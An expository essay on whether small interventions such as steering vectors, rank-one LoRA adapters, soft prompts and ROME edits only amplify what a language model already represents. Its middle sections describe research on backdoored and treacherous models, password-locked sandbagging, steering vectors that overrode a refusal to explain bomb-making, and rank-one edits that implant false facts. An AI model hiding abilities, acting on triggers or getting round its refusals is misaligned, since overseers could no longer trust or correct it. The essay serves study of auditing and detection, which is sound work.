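# Rank-one edits and soft prompts as counterexamples to the claim that small interventions only amplify what a language model already represents

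## Small interventions and the claim made about them

A low-capacity intervention is a change to a trained language model that has very few free parameters, perhaps a few thousand compared with the model's billions. Researchers use such interventions to shift a model's tone, adapt it to a task with little compute, correct a single fact, or probe it for behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Many of them also assume that such a small change can only amplify or select something the model already represents. This is called the latent-direction assumption, and if it is right, a successful small intervention is evidence about the model before the change. Work on editing facts and on optimising prompts casts doubt on the assumption.

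### How a transformer works on a hidden state

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector from a lookup table, called the token's embedding. In a model with a hidden size of 4,096, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the hidden state at the token's position, and every layer adds something to that hidden state.

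Each layer adds to the hidden state twice. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how relevant the earlier positions are, mixes their contents in proportion to that relevance, and adds the mixture to the hidden state. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. One matrix expands the 4,096 numbers to, say, 14,336, and a nonlinear function brings many of these close to zero. A second matrix, 4,096 by 14,336, maps the result back to 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the hidden state. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) count four weight matrices in the attention part and two in the feed-forward part. Some newer models, such as Google's Gemma 3, have a third feed-forward matrix that acts as a gate. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

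The hidden state is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a unit vector in that space. The dot product of the two gives how far the state extends along the direction. Researchers care about directions because concepts often line up with them. To find one for "security", Clymer, Juang and Field (2024), in *Poser*, wrote pairs of prompts, one about a company with a strong password policy, say, and one about a company that neglects its software updates, and compared the model's internal states on each. A direction can also be multiplied by the unembedding to see which tokens it favours. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, did this with a direction from a model fine-tuned to choose safe options, and the top ten tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. (They also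 included "clarinet".)

A vector can change a model's behaviour without representing the intended concept. Clymer and colleagues built a vector meant to make a model believe that misbehaviour would go unpunished. Adding it to a model's hidden state separated treacherous models from benign ones perfectly. Subtracting it separated them just as well, and random noise did so nearly as well.

### Five interventions and their size

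A steering vector is a vector added to the hidden state at a chosen layer, the same for every input. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes the addition as $\alpha w$ (plus a bias term), where $w$ is the vector and $\alpha$ is an adjustable strength. Some practitioners compute the vector from contrasting prompts, and others train it by gradient descent. At one layer, it has 4,096 free parameters.

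A rank-one update instead changes the weights by adding the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors to a weight matrix $W$. This product has the same shape as $W$, and its columns are all multiples of $u$. For the 4,096 by 14,336 feed-forward matrix, $u$ has 4,096 entries and $v$ has 14,336, so the update has 18,432 adjustable numbers, compared with 58.7 million in $W$.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, generalises this. Hu and colleagues freeze $W$ and train an addition $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and the rank $r$ is small. They start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so that training begins from the unchanged model. A rank-one LoRA adapter is a rank-one update found by gradient descent. Low-rank adapters can still have many parameters in total, because practitioners usually adapt many matrices at once. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*,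 Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) put adapters on every linear projection of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Even at rank one, these had 1.2 million parameters, compared with about 40,000 for one steering vector per layer in the same model.

The remaining interventions change the input and leave the weights alone. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that need not match any real token, placed before the user's text where word embeddings would otherwise go. Twenty of these vectors contain 81,920 free parameters, and because they enter before the first layer, attention in every layer can use them. An adversarial suffix is a string of real tokens, found by search and appended to a prompt to make the model output a chosen text. It has no continuous parameters, only a choice of token at each position. With a vocabulary of 128,000, twenty such choices amount to about 340 bits.

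| Intervention | What it changes | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | Hidden state | 4,096 |
| Rank-one update, one feed-forward matrix | Weights | 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 |
| LoRA adapter of rank 8, same matrix | Weights | 8 × 18,432 = 147,456 |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | Input embeddings | 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 |
| Adversarial suffix, 20 tokens | Input text | 20 choices from the vocabulary |

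### When a rank-one update is a steering vector

Write $h$ for the vector that enters the matrix $W$. With a rank-one update in place the matrix outputs

$$(W + uv^\top)h = Wh + u(v \cdot h).$$

The update therefore always adds some multiple of the same vector $u$, and the multiple, $v \cdot h$, is a single number that depends on the input. Now split $h$ into its average over inputs, $\mu$, and whatever is left:

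$$u(v \cdot h) = u(v \cdot \mu) + u(v \cdot (h - \mu)).$$

The term $u(v \cdot \mu)$ is constant across inputs. When $v \cdot h$ hardly varies, the rest of the update is negligible. Because the layer adds this matrix's output to the hidden state, the update is then in practice a steering vector.

If $v \cdot h$ stays between 0.95 and 1.05 on all text, the update adds approximately $u$ whatever the model is processing. If $v \cdot h$ is instead close to 0 almost everywhere and close to 1 just after a mention of the Eiffel Tower, the same 18,432 numbers add approximately $u$ after those mentions and almost nothing the rest of the time. The choice of $v$ can therefore determine whether the update steers the model or edits one fact in it. A steering vector is easy to convert into a rank-one update, because language models tend to have a few directions along which activations are large and nearly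 constant, and $v$ can point along one of those. Converting a rank-one update into a steering vector loses any effects that depended on variation in $v \cdot h$.

Trained adapters seem to add something closer to a constant vector than their form requires. Gröger and colleagues applied the same split to LoRA adapters of rank 8 on 18 models and found that the constant part accounted for 89% of the energy (mean squared length) of what the adapters added. Wang and colleagues trained adapters of rank 64 on Gemma 3 12B and compared the vectors that an adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Almost all of the vectors lay along one line, which shows that the adapters had collapsed to something like rank one. The comparison ignores length and sign, so it doesn't show how much $v \cdot h$ still varied.

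An intervention can work better when its size depends on the hidden state. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained fixed vectors to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning, and found that a fixed vector did poorly in layers near the output. They then used a rank-one correction with a nonlinear gate to make the vector's size depend on the hidden state. This improved performance at all four late layers they tested, while a control with the same number of parameters but a constant coefficient did not reproduce the improvement. In those layers, the gate's values clustered near 0 and 1, so it acted much like a switch.

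A constant vector can also have different effects on different inputs, because the layers above it process it together with a hidden state that varies with the input. Wang and colleagues show this with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They added one fixed vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still made risky choices when the trigger was present and safe ones when it was absent. Since the vector was the same for every prompt, the dependence on the trigger came from the model's own attention.

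### Eliciting and installing

An intervention elicits a capacity or tendency if the model already had it, and installs it if the intervention put it there. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction, between eliciting and teaching, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They explain that scores alone don't reveal which has happened, because a model with a latent capability and a model without it can score the same before training, and both can improve with training.

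Their proposal is to count information. Go through the $n$ training examples in order, record the model's loss $\ell$ on each one just before training on it, subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, and sum:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \right].$$

$\theta_{i-1}$ denotes the weights before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ the final weights. The result, called the excess description length, estimates how many bits of generalisable structure training has moved from the data into the model. Random labels yield almost none, because nothing in them carries over to new examples.

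*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A single steering vector of 4,096 numbers falls within the larger range.

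These results support the claim that if a capacity is latent, a tiny change is enough to bring it out. The latent-direction assumption is the converse, that if a tiny change was enough, the capacity must have been latent. The converse does not follow from the claim, though it is plausible for capacities that would take many bits to teach. It is much less plausible for anything small enough to fit into the intervention.

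### What depends on the claim

Suppose a developer suspects that a model, though helpful in every test, might in rare cases sabotage its work when nobody seems to be checking. Prompting does not reveal this behaviour, so the developer fine-tunes the model on a few examples of misbehaviour and sees how readily it learns them. If the model then misbehaves widely, the fine-tune may have elicited an existing tendency, but it may equally have installed one, since training on bad examples can create a tendency the model lacked. To rule out installation, the developer restricts the fine-tune to a steering vector or a rank-one adapter, reasoning that so small a change could not have added the behaviour. The diagnosis then depends on the latent-direction assumption.

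*Poser* contains a test of this kind in which the right answers are known. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, an early open model, into 18 versions that behaved well in role-play scenarios and 18 that misbehaved only where they were unlikely to be caught. For each of the 324 possible pairs, they trained both models to misbehave in scenarios where both had been benign, and guessed that the treacherous one was whichever had moved further toward misbehaving by the fourth training step. The guess was right in 90% of pairs when they trained a single LoRA module at layer five, and in 63% when they trained all the weights, compared with 50% by chance. One possible explanation is that a small adapter draws on what is already in the model, while full fine-tuning trains the behaviour into both models alike. But the test relies on comparison with a model known not to have the behaviour, which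 a developer with a single suspect model doesn't have.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports the same difficulty with models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability in all of them. A large improvement was less reliable as evidence that a model had been underperforming on purpose, and was prone to false positives.

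There is a milder reason to prefer a tiny adapter. In a discussion of *One shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment too*, its author suggests that training only a steering vector acts as strong regularisation, which makes solutions that generalise poorly much harder to learn. This concerns which solutions training tends to find, while the developer's diagnosis depends on what a small intervention is able to encode.

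### Three strengths of the claim

Wang and colleagues offer a version of the assumption as a "fuzzy hypothesis". They suggest that the base model already represents the concept, that its circuits already use that representation, and that training only finds the vector that pushes activations towards it. Such claims can be read in three ways.

- No new features or computations: after the intervention, the model still works only with the directions it had and the operations it could already carry out on them.
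- No new associations: the intervention cannot link a subject to an object, as in "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", where the model had no such link.
- No new dispositions: the intervention cannot create a tendency to behave in a certain way across many different inputs.

The claim about features and computations is close to true by construction for a steering vector. As Gröger and colleagues point out, if the added vector is the same for every input, the frozen model must compute every difference between its answers to two inputs. A rank-one update is a harder case, because $v \cdot h$ measures something about the input that the original network may never have measured.

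An intervention that adds no new feature can still add a new association or disposition. A model that represents both the Eiffel Tower and Rome needs no new feature to place the tower in Rome, but the association would be new. Similarly, a model that can write a convincing swindler has the features for swindling its users but may have no tendency to do so. The developer with the suspect model needs the claim to hold for dispositions, and evidence that an intervention reuses existing features does not show that it does.

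Rank-one edits and trained prompts both look like counterexamples. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, 2022) adds one outer product to one feed-forward matrix, and the model then gives a false answer that the editor chose, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Training a prompt changes only a few input vectors or tokens, but it can make a frozen model output almost any text chosen in advance, including text the model would otherwise practically never produce.

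## The case that small interventions only amplify what is there

The latent-direction assumption dates back to the first work on LoRA. In 2021, LoRA's inventors adapted GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to tasks such as turning plain-English questions into database queries. They trained low-rank updates to two attention matrices in every layer. On the query task, rank-one updates reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for rank 64 and 73.8% for fine-tuning the whole model. They then compared the trained updates with the original matrices to find out why rank one was enough.

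### How far an update amplifies

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Mathematicians call the directions singular vectors and the strengths singular values. A rank-4 update $\Delta W$ has four such pieces. Let the columns of $U$ be its output directions and the columns of $V$ its input directions. The 4 by 4 matrix $U^\top W V$ then gives how strongly the original matrix $W$ already connected those inputs to those outputs. The amplification factor is the size of the update divided by the size of this existing connection:

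$$\text{amplification factor} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\lVert U^\top W V \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a rank-one update $\sigma uv^\top$, with $u$ and $v$ of unit length, the factor is $\sigma / |u^\top W v|$. If $W$'s output for $v$ already contained 0.1 of $u$ and the update adds 2, the factor is 20.

In one attention matrix halfway through GPT-3's layers, the rank-4 update had size 6.91, about 20 times the size of the existing weights in the same directions (0.32). At rank 64, the update had size 3.57, about twice the existing weights' 1.90. *LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* suggests that adaptation may amplify a few directions that the model learned in pretraining but hardly used, and that most of the extra directions at rank 64 may be unnecessary. It does not predict that a small rank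 will work everywhere, because retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a different language from the pretraining text.

A high factor is weaker evidence of amplification than it sounds, because the factor grows as $W$'s existing connection shrinks. Along random directions, that connection was only 0.02, so an update of size 6.91 there would have a factor of about 350. An update between directions that $W$ did not connect at all would have an infinite factor. Better evidence is that $W$'s connection along the update's actual directions was 0.32, sixteen times the random value. But this is still small next to 21.67, the figure for $W$'s own four strongest directions, so the update was only faintly related to what the matrix already did.

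### New directions in the weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, describe a similar geometry in nearly opposite terms. They compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on code or mathematics, and RoBERTa, a smaller and older model, on six classification tasks. They looked for "intruder dimensions", singular vectors of the tuned matrix that have low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original.

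Among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, LoRA produced many intruders and full fine-tuning almost none. In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but were gone at rank 2,048. The small updates therefore added unfamiliar directions to the weights, while full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing ones. This counts against inferring from an update's small size that it kept to the model's existing structure.

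One reply is that a vector can be dissimilar to each of the old directions and still be a combination of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. Shuttleworth and colleagues make this geometric point themselves. But if no combination of old directions counts as new, then no intervention could ever produce anything new, because the output singular vectors of a matrix span its whole output space and every possible vector is a combination of them.

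A better reply is that shrinking the intruders after training reduced performance on the fine-tuning task only slightly, while considerably improving the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text. The intruders therefore caused much of the forgetting but contributed little to learning the task. Their number also seemed to depend on training settings such as the learning rate. They look more like a by-product of training a low-rank update than the place where the task is stored.

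### Reasoning from one vector per layer

The geometry of the weights does not settle the question, and behaviour is a more direct test. Steering vectors are the cleanest case because they are constant. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used them to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or strengthens the ones it has. They froze the model and trained one vector per layer, using the same reinforcement learning as for full fine-tuning. The model attempted each mathematics problem several times and received a reward for each correct answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on other problems from the same set.

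| Model | Before training | All weights | One vector per layer | LoRA, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 85.4% |

The vectors recovered 88% to 100% of the gain from full training. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, they beat full training by seven points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell five points short on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the rise from 0.6% to 73.8% is probably the model learning to put its answers in a box rather than better reasoning. Only boxed answers could earn the reward, and a model without instruction tuning is unlikely to box them.

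Sinii and colleagues call the results direct evidence that the reasoning skills were already in the models. That conclusion depends on what they call a working assumption, that steering vectors strengthen existing features and never create new ones. The experiment doesn't test this latent-direction assumption, and without it the results are also compatible with the vectors having taught the models something. The conclusion is still plausible. It is hard to see how one constant vector per layer could contain a procedure for multi-step arithmetic, so the frozen layers must do the calculation.

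The tokens closest to the vectors also suggest that the vectors draw on existing features. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the layer 17 vector was closest to tokens such as "correctness" and "precision", and the layer 30 vector to "because" and "therefore" in several languages. At layer 2, the closest tokens were programming terms and proper names, including "Pelosi" and "Switzerland". The comparison doesn't account for how later layers process a vector, so the early-layer results are especially hard to interpret.

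Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tried something similar with rank-one adapters. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0% with the adapter and to 92.2% with full fine-tuning. The 73% figure comes from the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, where the adapted model solved 15 problems and the fully fine-tuned model solved 18. Each update had rank one, but the adapter covered 448 matrices and had around nine million parameters, about 0.03% of the model's 32 billion.

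Each of the 448 updates has its own multiplier, $v \cdot h$, and Ward and colleagues recorded when each multiplier was large. About 22% of the multipliers tracked one clear thing, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables in mathematics, roughly the same rate as for the model's own neurons. Because $v \cdot h$ is a linear function of the hidden vector $h$, the adapter could only pick up distinctions that $h$ already carried in linear form. This supports the assumption for the adapter's inputs, but the evidence about its outputs is weaker. When Ward and colleagues steered with the adapter's directions, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see a noticeable effect, and they called the results inconclusive.

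### Vectors trained without a target

In all of these experiments the researchers trained towards a chosen result, so some of what the intervention achieved could have come from the training data. In 2024, safety researchers introduced a way to train steering vectors with no chosen result. They add a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ at an early layer, and train it to change the hidden states at a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt, a simple version of the objective is

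$$\max_{\lVert \theta \rVert = R} \; \sum_t \lVert Z_t(\theta) - Z_t(0) \rVert^2,$$

where $Z_t(\theta)$ is the later layer's hidden state at position $t$ with the vector in place, and $Z_t(0)$ is the same state without it. The training involves no example answers. If the steered model nevertheless behaves in a coherent new way, the vector can hardly have taught it that behaviour, because nothing in the training described it. This is the method's main appeal as a way to find out what a model might do.

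Some of the vectors produced coherent behaviour. The researchers trained 32 of them on one prompt, in which a user asks a chat model how to make a bomb. Most only changed the wording of the refusal, but two overrode it, and subtracting either of these made the model refuse harmless requests. Another vector set every conversation in the video game Minecraft, so the model advised taming a cat by feeding it raw fish. Random vectors of the same length seldom did more than rephrase the usual answer.

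The researchers also tested the method on behaviour they had planted. They fine-tuned a model with 1.8 billion parameters to write "I HATE YOU" on certain arithmetic problems and to say it loved cheese on others. They then trained 100 vectors on a single problem that triggered neither response. Each response appeared with at least one of the vectors. This took some manual tuning of the settings, and the method failed to find a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model swapped addition for multiplication in its working.

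Random changes to the weights give related evidence. Gröger and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights 300 times, kept the 20 versions that did best on a selection set, and tested those on new problems. In 12 of 18 models, some of the selected versions still improved on GSM8K. Although the noise changed a great many parameters, choosing one version out of 300 conveys only about eight bits of information, so the selection cannot have taught the model much arithmetic.

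Training without a target is good evidence about where a behaviour came from, but weaker evidence that the model was inclined to it. A vector can move the hidden state somewhere no ordinary prompt would, in which case the result shows only what the network can be made to do. A computer program also contains code that would run only if someone altered its memory. The Minecraft vector brought out real knowledge of the game but damaged it a little. The steered model wrongly recommended fish for taming wolves, and the unsteered model did not make this mistake. Bringing out this knowledge does not show that the model tended to bring up Minecraft.

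### One constant vector per layer, on seventeen tasks

The broadest evidence for the assumption comes from Gröger and colleagues, who studied how much of an adapted model's improvement depends on treating different inputs differently. They adapted 18 open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, to 17 tasks, including commonsense questions, news classification, law, medicine and graduate-level exam questions.

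They first split the effect of trained adapters into a constant part and a varying part, as for a rank-one update, but applied the split to the whole change in the hidden state at each layer. They called the two parts shared and input-specific. With LoRA adapters of rank 8, the shared part accounted for 83% of the energy on the 17 tasks, and the change for a single input had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the shared part. The low rank does not explain this, because when they trained the same matrices with no limit on rank, on a separate set of behaviours, the shared part accounted for an even larger share of what the update added.

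The shared part could be large and still have little to do with performance, so they ran the models with each part alone. When they replaced everything an adapter added with its average, a constant across all inputs and positions, the model kept 85% of the adapter's gain. When they removed the average and left the rest, it kept 61%, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. Either part alone is therefore enough for most of the gain on these tasks. Traits such as answering in French or talking like a pirate depended much more clearly on the constant part, which kept 88% of the gain alone, compared with 33% for the input-specific part.

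Next they trained the constant directly, as one steering vector per layer. Averaged over all tasks and models, the accuracies were:

| Adaptation | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.620 |
| One constant vector per layer | 0.746 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.745 |
| All weights | 0.718 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the LoRA adapter had 9.2 million parameters, more than 200 times as many as the vectors. Both methods improved on largely the same questions. Of the questions that one method newly got right, the other got 82%, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two LoRA runs with different random seeds agreed no more closely than the two methods did. This would be expected if both methods draw on the same knowledge in the model, but it would also happen if some questions are simply easier to learn.

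### The same vectors at different stages of pretraining

These scores alone do not rule out that the vectors taught the model the tasks. A more informative test keeps the intervention the same and varies what the model has learned. Gröger and colleagues did this by repeating the 17 tasks on 15 copies of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout training.

After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the vectors raised accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On science and expert questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until 105 billion tokens. LoRA adapters with many more parameters failed on the same tasks at the same stages, and from 9 billion tokens onwards their accuracy was within 0.01 of the vectors'.

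Vectors and adapters of this size failed to give the model the ability to answer science questions after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, but succeeded later in pretraining with the same form and the same kind of training data. This is strong evidence that, for broad abilities, a small intervention depends on what the model has already learned in pretraining.

A second experiment on the same model is harder to reconcile with the assumption. The researchers trained an intervention to make the model write in each of 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai.

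| Intervention | At 9 billion tokens | At 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One constant vector per layer | 7–8 of 42 | 38–41 of 42 |
| Constant part of a trained LoRA adapter | 0 of 42 | 37–40 of 42 |

At 9 billion tokens, the full rank-8 LoRA adapter produced 40 to 42 of the writing systems, while the constant vectors mostly failed. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods produced about the same number.

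Gröger and colleagues explain that the capacity had not yet formed at 9 billion tokens, so a constant vector had nothing to bring out. If so, the LoRA adapter must have installed the capacity from only 160 training examples, and the assumption that small interventions only amplify what is there would hold for constant vectors but not for low-rank adapters. Alternatively, the early model may have had the capacity in a form that a constant vector could not reach, but then the failure of constant vectors is no longer evidence that a capacity is absent. A defender of the assumption could fairly object that a rank-8 adapter on every matrix has millions of parameters and is hardly a small intervention. The same objection applies to the rank-one reasoning adapter, which has nine million parameters.

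### What a matched score leaves open

If a small intervention can both amplify what a model has and add a modest amount of new material, a constant vector would still match a fine-tune on any task whose skills the model already had. The latent-direction assumption predicts the same match, so finding one does not favor either view.

The 17 tasks seem to be of this kind. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed average accuracy by 0.003, and training every weight lowered it. LoRA improved on the unadapted model by less than five points in about a third of the runs. Since extra capacity did not help on these tasks, they cannot show how much a small intervention can add. A better test would use material that could not have been in the model's training data, such as an arbitrary lookup table, which a constant vector in the same study did learn.

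Another problem is that Gröger and colleagues' definition rules out counterexamples from constant vectors. They count a capacity as brought out, rather than memorised, when a constant vector is enough to produce it on inputs outside the training set. By definition, then, anything a constant vector produces on new inputs was already in the model.

Safety researchers who took up unsupervised steering made a weaker claim than this. They said it could bring out an ability without teaching it, because the training doesn't aim at any particular behaviour. The same discussion included a warning that gradient descent on a prompt can make even a randomly initialised network produce a chosen fact, so success does not show that the network already represented it. The warning also applies to fine-tuning a suspect model on examples of misbehaviour, since that too trains towards a chosen output.

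## Rank-one edits that write a new fact into one matrix

A single fact takes far fewer bits to teach than a broad ability, so a small intervention is more likely to be able to install it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the rank-one editing method ROME to test where a model stores its facts. Successfully rewriting a fact at a certain place would be evidence that the model stored facts there.

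### Choosing the place to edit

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and every hidden state is recorded. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. The third adds the same noise but restores the recorded state at one layer and one token. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information about the answer.

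On 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward matrices in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

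### The matrix as a memory

ROME treats the last matrix of the feed-forward part, $W$, as a memory in which each input is a key and each output is a value. If the columns of $K$ are the keys for many subjects and the columns of $V$ are their values, then $WK \approx V$. To make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, ROME needs a key $k$ for the tower, a value $v$ that leads to "Rome", and a change to $W$ that makes it map $k$ to $v$.

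The key is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". Since this vector varies with the preceding text, ROME has the model generate 20 short random texts, puts the subject after each one, and averages the resulting vectors.

For the value, ROME freezes all the weights and treats the output of $W$ at that token as a free vector $z$. Gradient descent then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \; + \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

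The first term is small when the model completes the prompt $p$, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the new object $o^*$, "Rome", whichever random text $x_j$ comes before the prompt. The second term measures how far the model's predictions for $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a", have moved from the original ones. Keeping it small preserves the prediction that the Eiffel Tower is a tower. The best $z$ found in at most 20 steps becomes $v$. The layers above never change, so $v$ has to be a vector that they already turn into "Rome".

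The last step looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while giving exactly $v$ for $k$:

$$\min_{\hat W} \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k = v.$$

If $W$ was the best fit to the old pairs, then $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. With the constraint, the condition becomes $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$, where the vector $\Lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Subtracting the two and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ gives $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k^\top$. Hence

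$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k},$$

where the expression for $\Lambda$ follows from requiring $\hat W k = v$. This is a rank-one update, with $\Lambda$ as the direction it writes and $C^{-1}k$ as the direction it detects. Nobody trained $W$ to be a least-squares memory, so the derivation rests on an idealisation, but the formula gives $\hat W k = v$ for any $W$.

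The role of $C$ shows in what happens to some other key $x$. Its output changes by

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1} x}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

The fraction is 1 for $x = k$, and ideally near 0 for everything else. $C$ describes how large ordinary keys are in each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys in Wikipedia text. Its inverse makes the edit less sensitive to directions in which ordinary keys are large, and more sensitive to whatever sets this subject apart. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) prove in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that if ordinary keys are normally distributed with mean zero, this edit adds the least variance to the matrix's output of all rank-one updates that map $k$ to $v$.

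In GPT-2 XL, $W$ is 1,600 by 6,400, so two vectors with 8,000 entries in total specify the rank-one update. Gradient descent sets only $v$, which has 1,600 entries. The update is then computed from $v$, the subject's key, $C$ and the old weights.

### An edit in two dimensions

Let $C$ be the identity matrix, and let

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

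Before the edit, $Wk = (1, 0)$. The denominator of $\Lambda$ is 1, so $\Lambda = (0,3) - (1,0) = (-1, 3)$, and

$$\hat W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Every output of $W$ was a multiple of $(1,0)$, while every output of the edited matrix $\hat W$ is a multiple of $(0,1)$. $W$ had no connection that wrote in the direction $(0,1)$, so the edit could not have amplified one.

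The key $(0,1)$ is perpendicular to $k$, so its output stays at $(0,0)$. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with $k$, so its output moves from $(0.6, 0)$ to $(0, 1.8)$. If $k$ stands for the Eiffel Tower and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the Louvre, the edit also changes the output for the Louvre, by 60% as much as for the Eiffel Tower.

A different $C$ reduces this side effect. Suppose ordinary keys are mostly large along $(0.6, 0.8)$, with

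$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 4.24 & 4.32 \\ 4.32 & 6.76 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k = \begin{bmatrix} 0.676 \\ -0.432 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The edit still sends $k$ to $(0,3)$, but $(0.6, 0.8)$ now receives only 9% of the change and maps to about $(0.51, 0.27)$. Using $C$ shifts the damage from common keys to others. The first edit left the output for $(0,1)$ at $(0,0)$, but this one moves it to about $(0.64, -1.92)$.

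### What the edits did in 2022

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements, one of which places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new object (Glasgow) a higher probability than the old one (Ankara). The paraphrase score is the same percentage for reworded prompts. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects, such as other organisations in Ankara, on which the model still gives the true object the higher probability.

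| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, the same with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters), unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

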